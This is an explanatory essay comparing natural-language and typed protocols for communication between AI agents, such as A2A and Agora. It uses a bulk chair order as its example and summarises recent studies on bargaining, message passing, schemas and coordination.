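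Commercial law already fills some gaps in contracts with words that no schema could define. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs most sales of goods in the United States, delivery is due within a "reasonable time" if the parties haven't set a date. If an unforeseen event excuses a seller from delivering on time, the seller must still notify the buyer "seasonably", which also means within a reasonable time unless the parties agreed on a period. What is reasonable depends on the circumstances. Two days' silence about missing conference chairs might do no harm in January but ruin the conference on 27 February. An LLM that knows when the conference starts can take that into account, while a typed rule must specify a number of hours.

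Legal scholars call "within 24 hours" a rule and "within a reasonable time" a standard. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers who set a speed limit of 55 miles per hour decide what is too fast before anyone drives, whereas a ban on "excessive speed" leaves that to a court afterwards. A rule costs more to write, because someone has to work out the right number in advance, but a standard costs more each time someone has to apply it or predict how a court will. In a simplified model where a rule costs *F* more to write and a standard costs *c* more per use, the rule is cheaper overall after more than *F*/*c* uses. If *F* is $10,000 and *c* is $2, that threshold is 5,000 uses.

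Kaplow's reasoning favours rules for common, similar events and standards for rare, varied ones. The Agora protocol makes a similar division, keeping prose for rare exchanges. LLMs lower *c* because they can apply a standard in seconds, and they may also lower *F* by helping to draft rules. But *c* must also include the disputes that arise when two parties apply the standard differently, and these could be its largest part.

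*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) offers an account of where an agent's sense of what is reasonable could come from. On this theory, people usually decide how to behave by completing a pattern, in effect asking what a person like them does in a situation like this one, rather than by calculating which act brings the best result. The answer varies with role and setting, so a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be out of place from a customer-service agent. People can state explicit norms, but they follow implicit ones without being able to say exactly what they are. Both depend on what a community tends to approve and disapprove of, which can change.

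An LLM completes patterns it learned from text in which people apply both explicit and implicit norms. If the theory is right, a sales agent could know how to break bad news to a customer even though nobody has written the rule down, while a schema would capture only the explicit norms. But if norms belong to communities, as the theory also suggests, agents that learned from different examples or work under different companies' instructions may disagree about what counts as prompt notice. Disapproval also does little to restrain an agent that will never deal with the same buyer again. Experiments can test whether groups of agents develop shared norms unaided.

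The argument from incompleteness is strong because no designer can list every event, but it supports the use of judgement more than the use of prose. The seller's agent could judge that it ought to warn the buyer today and then send a typed "delay" message with a new date. Agents need prose when the content itself is new, as with the offer of 100 chairs in another colour, and a free-text field would be enough for that.

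### Written instructions in daily use

Programmers already direct agents with written norms on a large scale. AGENTS.md is a plain text file of instructions for any coding agent that works on a software project. It might describe how the project is organized, which tests to run and what style to follow. The file's name is a fixed convention, but its contents are prose. Coding agents from different companies can read the same instructions, though Claude Code looks for them in a file called CLAUDE.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public projects with such a file.

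Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether the files help. They ran four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written a file, and on 300 tasks from well-known projects that had none. Each combination tried every task without a file and with a model-generated one, and also tried the 138 tasks with the developers' own file. Hidden tests then checked the code.

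Neither kind of file made a clear difference to the share of tasks solved. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.21), and the generated files lowered it slightly. Costs went up by more than 20%. The agents' logs show that they followed the instructions well and, in doing so, explored more of the code and ran more tests, which probably explains the increase.

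Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects. Each agent tried each task three times under each of three conditions:

| Share of runs that passed | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| AGENTS.md always in view | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Notes to consult when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

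The differences are within the noise, and a study this small would miss even a 30-point effect nearly half the time. Khatri also examined runs that had narrowly failed. In one, the task called for renewing a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. The agent failed because it chose the wrong design, not because it lacked information about the project.

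One project's file included a warning that the full set of tests takes over 20 minutes, and this did seem to change Claude Code's behavior. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and its average time fell from about 45 minutes to 34. This evidence is tentative because it comes from four or five tasks, and Khatri found the pattern only after looking for an explanation of the times.

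The hidden tests in these studies check whether the code works, but a norm often serves some other purpose, so the results shouldn't be read as evidence against written norms. "Tell the buyer promptly if delivery will be late," for example, doesn't help a seller make chairs. The more relevant finding for coordination is that agents followed the instructions in the files. But in each case a single agent was reading one project's instructions, with no other company's agent involved and no reason to cheat.

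Written instructions can also raise an agent's success rate when they contain knowledge it lacks. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested "skills", folders of instructions for a type of task, on 40 tasks in fields from finance to cybersecurity. A small OpenAI model succeeded in 26.7% of runs without a skill and 42.5% with a human-written one.

### A sentence with two readings

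The most serious objection to natural language is that two models may read the same sentence differently without either noticing. In the chair order, the buyer's agent could mean arrival by 1 March while the seller's model records dispatch by that date. The seller's agent replies "Confirmed, 500 chairs by 1 March", both records look complete, and nobody learns of the mistake until the chairs fail to arrive. The typed "deliver_by" field was ambiguous in the same way, but its designers can define it once for everyone who uses it, whereas each pair of models using prose has to settle the meaning again in each exchange.

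Xing and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which they call "semantic drift". They suggest that agents attach structured data, labels and references to shared vocabularies, and check incoming messages against local rules. These precautions are sensible, but they bring back part of what NLIP was meant to avoid.

Xu and Wu's experiment suggests how much a model can lose when it restates a text. When a simple program shortened the skills by keeping only some of the original sentences, the small model succeeded in 44.2% of runs, about as often as with the full text. When an LLM broke the skills into short instructions, success fell to 37.5% if a script then wrote these out as prose, and to 29.2% if the script arranged them under headings with labelled fields. The drop to 29.2% just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.08). The result still suggests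 that a restatement can look adequate but leave out something the reader needs, and that adding structure afterwards doesn't restore it.

Defenders reply that agents can ask questions, as people do. In A2A, the seller's agent can give a task the status "input required", which pauses it until the buyer answers a question. NLIP needs no special status because a question is just another message. But an agent asks only if its model detects uncertainty, so it won't ask if the model immediately settles on the dispatch date.

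The registrar in the Ecma slides reads back the stored record whether or not there is any doubt, but this check can still fail. In another example, the registrar asks an agent whether its operations are idempotent, and the agent answers that it can't interpret the message. The registrar stores "False" and reads this back as "You are A with URI U and do not support idempotency." The agent replies, "That is correct." The agent has confirmed a statement containing a term it had just failed to understand, though the slides present the exchange as a success.

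A read-back is most useful when it states a consequence of the message instead of repeating its words. If the buyer wants 500 chairs delivered by 1 March but the seller plans to ship them that day, "Confirmed, 500 chairs by 1 March" would not reveal the misunderstanding, while "The lorry leaves our factory on 1 March and should reach you on the 4th" would prompt the buyer's agent to object. Companies would have to require such read-backs for every date, quantity and price, even when neither model was in doubt, which would add another message and more work for both models to each order.

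## The case for combining the two

Most orders contain some details that appear every time, which suit a formal protocol, and some that nobody foresaw, which suit prose. Designers have therefore combined the two approaches. A2A specifies the outer structure of every message but leaves the content open. Another protocol, Agora, lets agents start in prose and switch to a stricter format once they have exchanged the same kind of message a few times.

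### The chair order in A2A 1.0

In A2A, the buyer's agent is the client because it requests the work, and the seller's agent is the remote agent because it does the work. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) divides an exchange into five steps: finding the Agent Card, reading it, sending a message, following the task and receiving the result.

The buyer's agent normally finds the card at a fixed path on the seller's website, though its owner can also supply the card directly or point the agent to a private directory. A2A doesn't define a standard directory, so the agent needs some other way to learn which furniture makers exist. Part of the seller's card might look like this:

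```json
{
  "name": "Furniture sales agent",
  "description": "Takes bulk orders for office and event furniture.",
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "bulk-order",
      "description": "Quotes for and accepts orders of 50 or more items.",
      "examples": ["Please quote for 200 folding tables."]
    }
  ]
}
```

The rest of the card lists the addresses where the agent takes messages, the protocol versions it supports, the login methods it accepts and the formats it can read. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, count 14 fields in a version 1.0 card, eight of them required. A program can confirm that all eight are present. But the name, description and skills contain ordinary text, and a model has to decide whether "event furniture" includes stacking chairs. It also has to decide whether to believe the text, which may be misleading or hostile.

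Next, the buyer's agent logs in by one of the listed methods. It might use an API key (a secret string the seller issued earlier) or OAuth 2.0 (a standard under which it presents a temporary token). A2A requires neither authentication nor the digital signature that would let a reader verify who published the card. A successful login ties the agent to an account but doesn't establish that the agent may spend $20,000. The companies have to settle that in a contract or in their own software.

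The buyer's agent can now send the order. Besides the parts described earlier, an A2A message has a role, which identifies the sender as the client or the remote agent. The chair order could use one part for text and another for structured data (leaving out the message's identifying number):

```json
{
  "role": "ROLE_USER",
  "parts": [
    {"text": "These are for a conference, so please tell us early if anything could delay them."},
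    {"data": {"item": "CHAIR-220", "quantity": 500, "deliver_by": "2027-03-01"}}
  ]
}
```

This split suits both kinds of content, since ordinary code can read the quantity and date, and a model can read the request for early warning. But A2A doesn't define "deliver_by", so the two companies still need a shared schema for the data part. They should also decide which part takes precedence if the two conflict, for instance if the text has 50 chairs and the data has 500.

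The seller's agent can reply at once with a message of its own or open a task, which has a number and moves through a fixed set of states:

| Task state | Example from the chair order |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The seller's agent has received the order |
| Working | It is checking stock or arranging delivery |
| Input required | It asks whether a warehouse delivery on a Sunday is acceptable |
| Authentication required | It needs further credentials before it can charge the buyer's account |
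| Completed | It has done what the buyer asked |
| Failed | It tried to fill the order and couldn't |
| Canceled | The buyer has called off the order |
| Rejected | The seller won't take the order |

The last four states end the task. The output arrives as an artifact, such as a PDF confirmation or a structured record. The buyer's agent can wait for the output, check the task's state periodically, keep a connection open for updates, or supply an address for notifications, which suits an order that takes weeks.

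The protocol's task states don't define when a chair order is "completed". If the seller's agent completes the task when it confirms the order in January, it has no open task through which to report the shortfall on 20 February. It would have to become a client and open a new task with the buyer's agent, which works only if the buyer's agent accepts tasks. If the companies agree that the task stays open until the chairs arrive, the seller's agent can switch it to "input required" on 20 February and ask whether the buyer will take 400 chairs now and 100 later. Both readings fit the protocol, but the second gives the buyer a much better chance of hearing about the delay in time.

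| Step | Software can check | A model or a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the card | The required fields are present and the two sides share a protocol version | Whether the skills fit the order, and whether the description is true |
| Logging in | The credentials are valid | Whether the agent has authority to place this order |
| Sending the message | The role is permitted and each part has a recognized type | What the text asks for |
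| Following the task | The state is permitted and the task is still open | What a question means, or why the task failed |
| Receiving the result | An artifact has arrived in an accepted format | Whether it satisfies the order |

The right-hand column contains most of what could go wrong with the order. The envelope is still useful because it lets a company write one program to record tasks, resume them after a crash and send each reply to the right place. That program works equally well for chairs, translations and hotel rooms, because A2A's designers didn't need to know anything about furniture to design the envelope.

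The online advertising industry has added its own stricter layer. Rijo reports that the sample agents from IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for advertising, mainly use MCP, with A2A for conversational queries. An advertiser's agent could then make a routine request as a tool call with typed arguments and ask about an unusual deal in prose.

### How far A2A has spread

Google announced A2A in April 2025 with more than 50 partners. When it handed the protocol to the Linux Foundation that June, Google said more than 100 companies supported it. The Linux Foundation's press release on the protocol's first year, *A2A protocol surpasses 150 organizations lands in major cloud platforms*, reports more than 150 supporting organizations. In August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).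 A2A Protocol's own announcement, *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), repeats the figure of 150 and says companies use A2A in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. It also lists built-in support from the cloud services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched for agents by requesting an Agent Card from each of 36.1 million registered domains taken from a public index of the web. They found 310 distinct valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains.

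Other counts come from sites that track programming interfaces. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found in August that 65 organizations published a card but only ten published one that a conforming client could read. By September a related catalogue, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, listed 421 providers with a card, and 258 of those cards met the 1.0 specification. Some of that increase may come from a wider search rather than new cards. Rijo's article also states that "only 5 of 22 AI firms use it", but this claim deserves little weight because it appears in a picture caption that names neither the firms nor the source of the count.

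| Figure | What it counts | What it can miss or overstate |
|---|---|---|
| More than 150 | Organizations that back the project | A backer need not run any A2A agent |
| 310 of 36.1 million | Valid cards on public domains | Agents inside companies or in private directories |
| 258 of 421 | Interface providers whose card meets the 1.0 specification | Companies outside the catalogue |
| 5 of 22 | AI firms that use A2A, on an unstated definition | Users in every other industry |

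A2A's many backers are therefore compatible with its small number of public cards. A bank could use A2A heavily between its own departments without publishing a card, and a software company could endorse the protocol without running any agents. The domain search probably also missed agents that companies host on subdomains. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also treated a card as valid only if it had all the fields that version 1.0 requires, which would exclude cards in the older, incompatible format.

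The low public count still matters for the chair buyer, because an agent seeking offers from furniture makers it has never dealt with has to find their cards, and in 2026 few companies of any kind published one. A better measure of use would be the number of tasks that agents with different owners complete together through A2A, but none of these figures approximates it.

### Agents that write their own protocols

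A2A leaves companies to agree on the fields inside the data part. With Agora, the agents can do this themselves. Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, designed it around a conflict between three aims, which they call the Agent Communication Trilemma:

- Versatility: agents can exchange many kinds of message, in content and in format.
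- Efficiency: running the agents and sending the messages costs little.
- Portability: developers need little work to support the protocol.

A standard interface for bank data is efficient and fairly easy to adopt, but agents can use it only for banking. Shared vocabularies can describe almost anything, but developers must program each agent to handle the terms. Natural language covers any topic and needs little programming, but each message requires an LLM call, which costs far more than running ordinary code.

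Agora doesn't remove this conflict for any single format. It lets agents choose a different format for each kind of exchange, and it gives the programming work to the LLMs. The choice depends mainly on how often an exchange occurs:

| Exchange | Form of the message | What handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, with an existing standard | The standard's format | Code that people wrote |
| Less frequent, or without a standard | Structured data | Code that the agents' models wrote |
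| Frequent for one side only | Structured data | Code on the busy side, a model on the other |
| Rare, or after the code has failed | Prose | A model on each side |

The chair order could well fall in the third row. A large furniture maker might receive thousands of orders a year, so it would have code to read them. The conference company might place only one, so its model could fill in the fields without anyone writing a program.

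To settle on a message format, the agents write a protocol document, a plain-text description with everything an agent needs to support the format. Each document's identifier is its hash, a short string calculated from the text. Any change to the text gives a different hash, so agents don't need a central body to assign names.

An Agora request contains the hash of the protocol document, a list of places to download it, and the body of the message. If the seller's agent already has code for that hash, it runs the code without calling its model. If it doesn't know the document, it downloads it, checks that the text matches the hash, then handles the message with its model or writes code for it. It can also reject the protocol. For a message in prose, the sender leaves the hash field empty.

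The matching hash proves that both agents have the same text, but not that they interpret it the same way. One model could still read "deliver_by" as the arrival date and the other as the dispatch date. If the agents wrote their orders in prose, their models would have to interpret the date again for each order. Under Agora, they interpret it once, when they write their code, and a mistake then repeats in every order until someone corrects it. A repeated mistake is easier to find and fix, though it may do more damage before anyone notices.

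### From a weather question to a hundred agents

Marro and colleagues demonstrated the process with two agents. One, running on Meta's Llama 3, managed bookings for guided tours of London, and the other, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, supplied weather forecasts.

1. The tour agent asked for the forecast in an English sentence, and the weather agent replied in English.
2. As the questions continued, the tour agent checked whether the weather agent already supported a suitable protocol. It didn't.
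3. The tour agent proposed a request with two fields, location and date. The weather agent specified the reply: temperature in degrees Celsius, precipitation in millimetres, and a condition that could be "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy" or "snowy".
4. The tour agent accepted, and each agent wrote code for its own side.
5. Later forecasts passed between the two programs without either model translating the messages.

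Negotiating the protocol and writing the code cost $0.043, while an exchange in prose cost $0.020 on average. The protocol therefore paid for itself by the third use. Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards uses the same arithmetic, except that here a model does the drafting.

The agents' list of weather conditions also shows a familiar weakness of rules, since it has no entry for fog or thunderstorms, either of which could ruin a tour. Under Agora, agents return to natural language when the code fails, but the code won't fail if the weather agent reports a foggy day as "cloudy".

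A larger demonstration used 100 agents, of which 85 were assistants with requests to fulfil and 15 offered services such as taxis, hotel rooms and restaurant meals. They ran on three models, from OpenAI, Meta and Google, and used two kinds of database. After three exchanges with a service on the same type of task, an assistant looked for an existing protocol. After five, it negotiated a new one if it had found none. A service asked for a negotiation after ten prose exchanges with any of the assistants. The agents shared their protocol documents through three databases, so an assistant could use a protocol that others had worked out.

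Handling 1,000 requests cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 in prose alone, a saving of nearly five times. The $7.67 was made up roughly as follows:

| Activity | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Exchanges in prose | 54% |
| Checking whether an existing protocol would suit | 22% |
| Writing code for protocols | 17% |
| Negotiating protocols | 6% |

Negotiation cost more per occurrence than any other activity, but it was rare enough to be the smallest cost overall. Checking existing protocols cost over three times as much in total. Similar protocols had sometimes appeared in different parts of the network, and the sender then chose which to use. A larger network could contain many near-duplicates, and choosing among them might cost more.

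The result is early, and the set-up was favourable. Every task took a single round of communication, many of the services were mock-ups, and the researchers had told each agent which services it could contact. They also made the traffic uneven, so that a few busy assistants sent many similar requests, the situation in which reusable code saves most. Marro and colleagues compared the two networks' costs but not how accurately they fulfilled the requests. All the agents belonged to one research team, so none had a reason to hide anything or to refuse a protocol that suited the other side better.

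### A shared format without a deal

Companies that bargain with each other do have such reasons. Lee's bargaining study, from September 2026, tested agents in this setting. The agents had to agree on the number of seats, the price per seat, the length of the contract, the level of support and the start date. Lee's software could list all 1,440 possible deals and so determine in every case whether any of them would satisfy both sides. In a third of the cases, none would.

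The agents worked under three conditions. They bargained in English, or first negotiated a compressed notation and then bargained in it, or used a notation that Lee supplied. These are the results for the main pair, the small OpenAI and Google models:

| | English | Negotiated notation | Supplied notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 118 | 135 | 112 |
| Deals | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Ended in impasse | 55% | 79% | 82% |
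| Ran out of turns | 44% | 15% | 18% |
| Average number of turns | 17.6 | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| Average cost to both sides together | 0.74 cents | 0.38 cents | 0.50 cents |

The experiment can't show which method of communication is better for making deals, because these models, with their reasoning switched off, could hardly do the task at all. They agreed on 121 formats but made only nine deals. That doesn't show that the notation hindered the bargaining, since they made just one deal in 118 conversations in English.

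Agreeing on a format proved much easier than agreeing on a purchase. With the supplied notation, both agents followed the format in more than 99% of their compressed messages on average but still made no deals.

Agreement on a negotiated format may also have been shallow. Lee recorded an agreement when one agent accepted the other's proposal, but had no tool to check whether the agents then followed the format, because each pair wrote its own. Each conversation also began with a short test of whether the agents could exchange a six-word challenge correctly. Across all the model pairs, the agents failed this test in 320 conversations, and in 206 of those they went on to "agree" on a format anyway.

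The conversations with a negotiated notation cost 52% as much as those in English, but this is weak support for Agora's approach because most of the saving came from agents giving up earlier. Where a deal was possible, they reached an impasse in 70 of 90 conversations with a negotiated notation and 39 of 77 in English. The notation itself saved little, since a turn in the supplied notation cost each party only 5% or 6% less than a turn in English.

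### When a format pays for itself

Whether a negotiated format saves money depends on how long the agents use it. Lee calculates the break-even point separately for each party:

*N* = *C* / (*e* × (1 − *d*))

Here *C* is the party's cost of negotiating the format, *e* is its cost per turn in English, and *d* is its cost per turn in the new format as a fraction of *e*. Suppose negotiating costs the chair buyer 6 cents, a turn in English costs 1 cent, and a turn in the new format costs 0.8 cents. The buyer saves 0.2 cents a turn and breaks even after 6 / 0.2 = 30 turns.

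Formatting errors delay the break-even point. If one message in ten breaks the format and each repair costs 1 cent, repairs cost an average of 0.1 cents a turn, which halves the saving and doubles the break-even point to 60 turns. If one message in five breaks the format, repairs cancel out the saving and the buyer never breaks even.

In Lee's main pair, one party would have needed about 70 turns and the other about 55. Caching, under which vendors charge less for text a model has recently processed, lowered these figures. But even in the most favourable calculation, a party needed about 20 turns, and the average English conversation lasted only 17.6.

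The weather agents, by contrast, broke even by the third use. Lee's formula explains most of the difference. The weather agents exchanged forecasts using code instead of models, so *d* was close to zero, and the break-even point was 0.043 / 0.020, or just over two uses. Lee's agents still called a model for every message, so *d* was about 0.95. With that value, the weather agents would have needed 0.043 / (0.020 × 0.05) = 43 uses.

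So a shorter notation saves little if a model still has to read and write it, while a format that lets code replace the model can save nearly all of the model's cost. Lee's study is therefore weak evidence against Agora, whose savings come mostly from code. The study does show where Agora is unlikely to help. Ordinary code can report whether CHAIR-220 is in stock or when a lorry will arrive, but it can't easily decide whether to accept a later delivery in return for a lower price. Agents that bargain will therefore still have to pay for their models, whatever format they use.

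### A saving for one side only

Each company pays for its own model, and a format that lowers the total bill can raise one side's share. Besides counting tokens differently, vendors charge different prices, and one may offer a larger discount for cached text than another. Suppose the chair seller spends as much on negotiating the format as the buyer does but saves only half as much per turn:

| | Buyer | Seller |
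|---|---|---|
| Cost of negotiating the format | 6 cents | 6 cents |
| Saving per turn | 0.2 cents | 0.1 cents |
| Break-even point | 30 turns | 60 turns |
| Net result after 50 turns | Gains 4 cents | Loses 1 cent |

Together they gain 3 cents, but a seller that looks only at its own bill should refuse.

In Lee's main pair, both parties paid about half as much as in English, mainly because the conversations were shorter. The savings were less even when Anthropic's Claude Haiku was paired with Alibaba's Qwen Flash. Without caching, the Claude side paid 20% less than in English and the Qwen side paid about the same. When the models could reuse 90% of the earlier text from a cache, the Claude side paid 34% less and the Qwen side paid 7% more. Agora's total of $7.67 combines the costs of every agent in the network, so it can't show how the savings were split.

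Lee suggests that companies could use a different notation in each direction, so that each side receives messages in a form its own model processes efficiently. This might create more arrangements that both would accept, but Lee didn't test it. A buyer that gains more could also compensate the seller by paying a higher price for the goods.

Neither step would be worth the trouble for a single order of 500 chairs. A whole conversation in Lee's study cost less than a cent, and the order is worth $20,000, so a format that made the two companies even slightly more likely to misunderstand each other would cost far more than it saved. A maker whose agent answers a million stock queries a year has much more to gain, and it can use code for those queries.

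## Does a fixed message format make coordination more reliable?

The chair order can fail in its form, content or use. In a failure of form, the buyer's agent writes "about five hundred" in a field that accepts only whole numbers, and the seller's software rejects the message. In a failure of content, the agent writes 50 when the buyer wanted 500, and the message passes every check. In a failure of use, every message is correct but the agents don't draw the right conclusion. One factory might report 400 chairs ready and another 100, but the sales agent still tells the buyer that it can't fill the order.

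### Passing coded messages among 25 agents

The most direct comparison of typed and free-text messages dates from November 2026. Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy (2026), in *CypherMAS*, gave each of 25 agents a coded message that it couldn't read and a decoder that worked on exactly one other agent's message. An agent succeeds if its message reaches the agent with the right decoder, the decoded text comes back, and a checking tool accepts it. Agents can write only to their neighbours, so most requests have to pass through others. The researchers used four networks:

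| Network | Who can write to whom | Steps from an agent to its decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent to the next one in a line | About 12 on average |
| Ring | The same, with the ends joined | 12 |
| Star | Every agent to one hub | 2 for most agents |
| Bipartite | Two groups, each agent only to members of the other group | 2 |

The task needs little reasoning, because every agent has a map of the network and knows who holds its decoder. So if an agent fails, it almost certainly communicated badly.

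With typed messages, an agent fills in fields for the message type, the coded text, its owner and the agent it should reach. With free text, the agent asks a neighbour in its own words to pass the text to the right agent and send back the result. Both versions use the same sending tool, which has a typed field for the recipient. The free-text version is therefore prose inside a structured message, like a text part in A2A, and the experiment doesn't test prose without any structure.

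Kostromin and colleagues ran eleven open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run, with between 4 billion and 753 billion parameters. Free text raised the average share of agents that succeeded for seven models and lowered it for four. The format made the most visible difference on the chain and the ring, as these four fairly capable models show:

| Share of agents that succeeded | Chain, typed | Chain, free text | Ring, typed | Ring, free text |
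|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Each figure is an average of only three runs. Qwen3.8-27B's 41-point gap on the chain is much larger than the variation between runs, so it is probably real. Gemma4-31B's 12-point loss on the ring could easily be chance, because its free-text runs alone had a standard deviation of 15 points. The researchers later ran four of the models ten times each and found much the same pattern, but those four did not include Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma4-31B.

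Qwen3.8-27B may have done so badly with typed messages because the protocol had no message type for forwarding an answer. In the error records for the chain, 36% of its agents had their messages decoded but never got the answer back. The typed version had a type for forwarding a request, but the agents in between had to forward answers using the type meant for returning a result, which may have confused some of them. An agent writing free text could ask its neighbour to send the result back. If this explanation is right, the problem is a gap in this particular protocol, like the missing delay message in the chair purchase, and a better set of message types might fix it. The instructions for the two versions also differ in other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of typing.

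Some of the weaker models also did better with free text, but only where messages passed through few agents. On the star, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 1% of the time with typed messages and 48% with free text (7% and 39% over ten runs). Kostromin and colleagues think this is because one sentence can carry the whole instruction when it passes through only one agent. On the ring, the same model almost never succeeded in either format.

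OpenAI's two gpt-oss models failed in both formats for a different reason. They can't send several messages in one step, so when two or more requests arrive together, they answer one and discard the rest. In the star network, where nearly everything goes through the hub, the smaller model's runs averaged 26 typed messages, 24 of which were requests that no agent acted on. Changing the format of the requests doesn't help, because the problem is how the models use them.

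Neither format was consistently cheaper. On the chain, GLM-5.2 sent an average of 1,248 typed messages per run, nearly half of them duplicates, at an estimated cost of $12.80. In free text, it sent an average of 573, at an estimated cost of $2.45. DeepSeek-V4-Flash sent more messages in free text (1,139) than in the typed format (581) because its agents kept asking each other for confirmation. GLM-5.2's total also varied a lot, and its typed average fell to 803 over ten runs.

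High success rates for individual agents can hide frequent group failures, which matter in systems such as supply chains where every link has to work. With typed messages on the ring, 97% of GLM-5.2's agents succeeded, but all 25 succeeded in only one of three runs. Across all the models, the whole ring finished in one of 33 typed runs and six of 33 free-text runs.

### When a message breaks the format

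Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, measured failures of form in an agent's requests to its tools. They gave a very small model (Qwen2.5, with half a billion parameters) eight software faults to diagnose, using tools that search logs, read files and run tests. The model received the rules for each tool either in prose, as a schema, or as a schema with detailed error messages that named the faulty field. The prose and the schemas contained the same information. The averages per run were:

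| | Prose | Schema | Schema with detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that broke the tool's rules | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid requests that didn't help with the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Valid requests that failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tasks solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The schema cut malformed requests by almost a third, but valid requests that were useless more than tripled. Together, the two kinds averaged 6.32 per run with prose and 6.75 with a schema. A malformed request fails before anyone can judge whether it was sensible, so a model with poor judgment will show more errors of judgment once its requests are valid. The increase in useless requests therefore doesn't mean that the schema led the model to make worse choices. The detailed error messages made no difference to the averages, probably because the model was too small to use them.

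The result is narrow, since a model that solves nothing can't show whether a schema helps to solve tasks. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, covered a much wider range, with ten models from about 7 billion parameters up to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Each model answered questions in three ways. It answered directly, or first wrote a plan in free text, or first wrote a plan in the schema required by CrewAI, a popular toolkit for building groups of agents. These are some of the results on school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH):

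| Model and test | Correct, no plan | Correct, schema plan | Correct, free-text plan | Outputs that broke the schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, school | 13.0% | 3.4% | 28.7% | 84.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, competition | 80% | 48% | 76% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1, competition | 86% | 60% | 84% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, competition | 94% | 93% | 94% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, competition | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0% |

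Qwen-7B broke the schema most of the time, and CrewAI's software then couldn't read the plan, even if its reasoning was sound. The same model did better with a free-text plan than with no plan, so planning itself wasn't the problem. The strongest models never broke the schema and lost little or no accuracy, but they took longer. With a schema plan, the two GPT-5.6 models took between 2.5 and 4 times as long as with no plan, and Claude Opus 5 took between 9 and 15 times as long. With a free-text plan, the GPT-5.6 models took at most 1.6 times as long and Claude Opus 5 at most 2.7 times, so most of the delay came from the schema step.

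Orogat and colleagues conclude that format errors are the main reason models below the frontier lose accuracy. GPT-4.1 doesn't fit this explanation. It never broke the schema, but on competition mathematics it lost 26 points with a schema plan and only two with a free-text plan. CrewAI builds its plans internally, so the researchers couldn't inspect them to find the cause. Writing in a prescribed structure may have made the plans worse, or CrewAI's extra step may have done harm in some other way.

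These tests involved single agents, and a plan that an agent writes for itself isn't a message to another company. But a badly formatted message would fail in the same way, because a seller's software can't use an order it can't parse, however sensible the order is.

### When a valid message has the wrong content

Once both agents can produce valid messages, the choice of format may have little effect on whether they succeed. In *GenCoord*, Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cooperate in the computer game Minecraft, with each agent knowing something the other needed. For example, one agent knows about an order for a crafting table, while the other knows which of them should build it. The first agent has to hand over the finished table if it is the builder, or planks if the second agent is.

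The agents settled this in a short command language, in JSON with the same fields, or in dialogue from which software then extracted the plan. Zhu and colleagues trained a small local model for each version:

| | Command language | JSON | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 128 of 128 | 128 of 128 | 128 of 128 |
| Tokens the models wrote | 79 | 268 | 266 |
| Bytes sent to the partner | 76 | 303 | 1,061 |
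| Median time to agree | 2.3 seconds | 7.1 seconds | 7.1 seconds |

All three versions worked every time. The command language was three times as fast as dialogue because the agents wrote less. JSON was just as structured but no faster than dialogue. With a larger model from DeepSeek, given only instructions and examples, the agents completed all 768 tasks in the command language and 766 in dialogue, but dialogue took 2.8 times as many output tokens.

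Each task had only two possible divisions of work, which made the tasks easy in that respect. The dialogue version also added some structure to the prose. Software extracted a structured plan from the local model's conversations, and the DeepSeek agents explicitly marked their proposals and acceptances. The results therefore support combining prose with a few fixed signals at least as much as they support prose alone.

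Failures appeared when the agents had to work out from written descriptions how to divide the work. Zhu and colleagues treated an agreed plan as a pair of commitments, like the seller's promise to deliver if the buyer accepts, and checked separately whether the agents kept their commitments and whether they completed the original task. In runs based on 32 descriptions, the agents failed 2,198 tasks after forming a commitment. In 2,181 of these, they kept their commitments but had committed to the wrong thing. A protocol that checks only whether agents keep their commitments would record all 2,181 as successes.

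A better model makes fewer errors of this kind. Zhu and colleagues tested how often models chose the right division of work based on 640 new descriptions. A small local model was right 95.94% of the time and DeepSeek's model 99.97%, although the message that followed had the same format for both.

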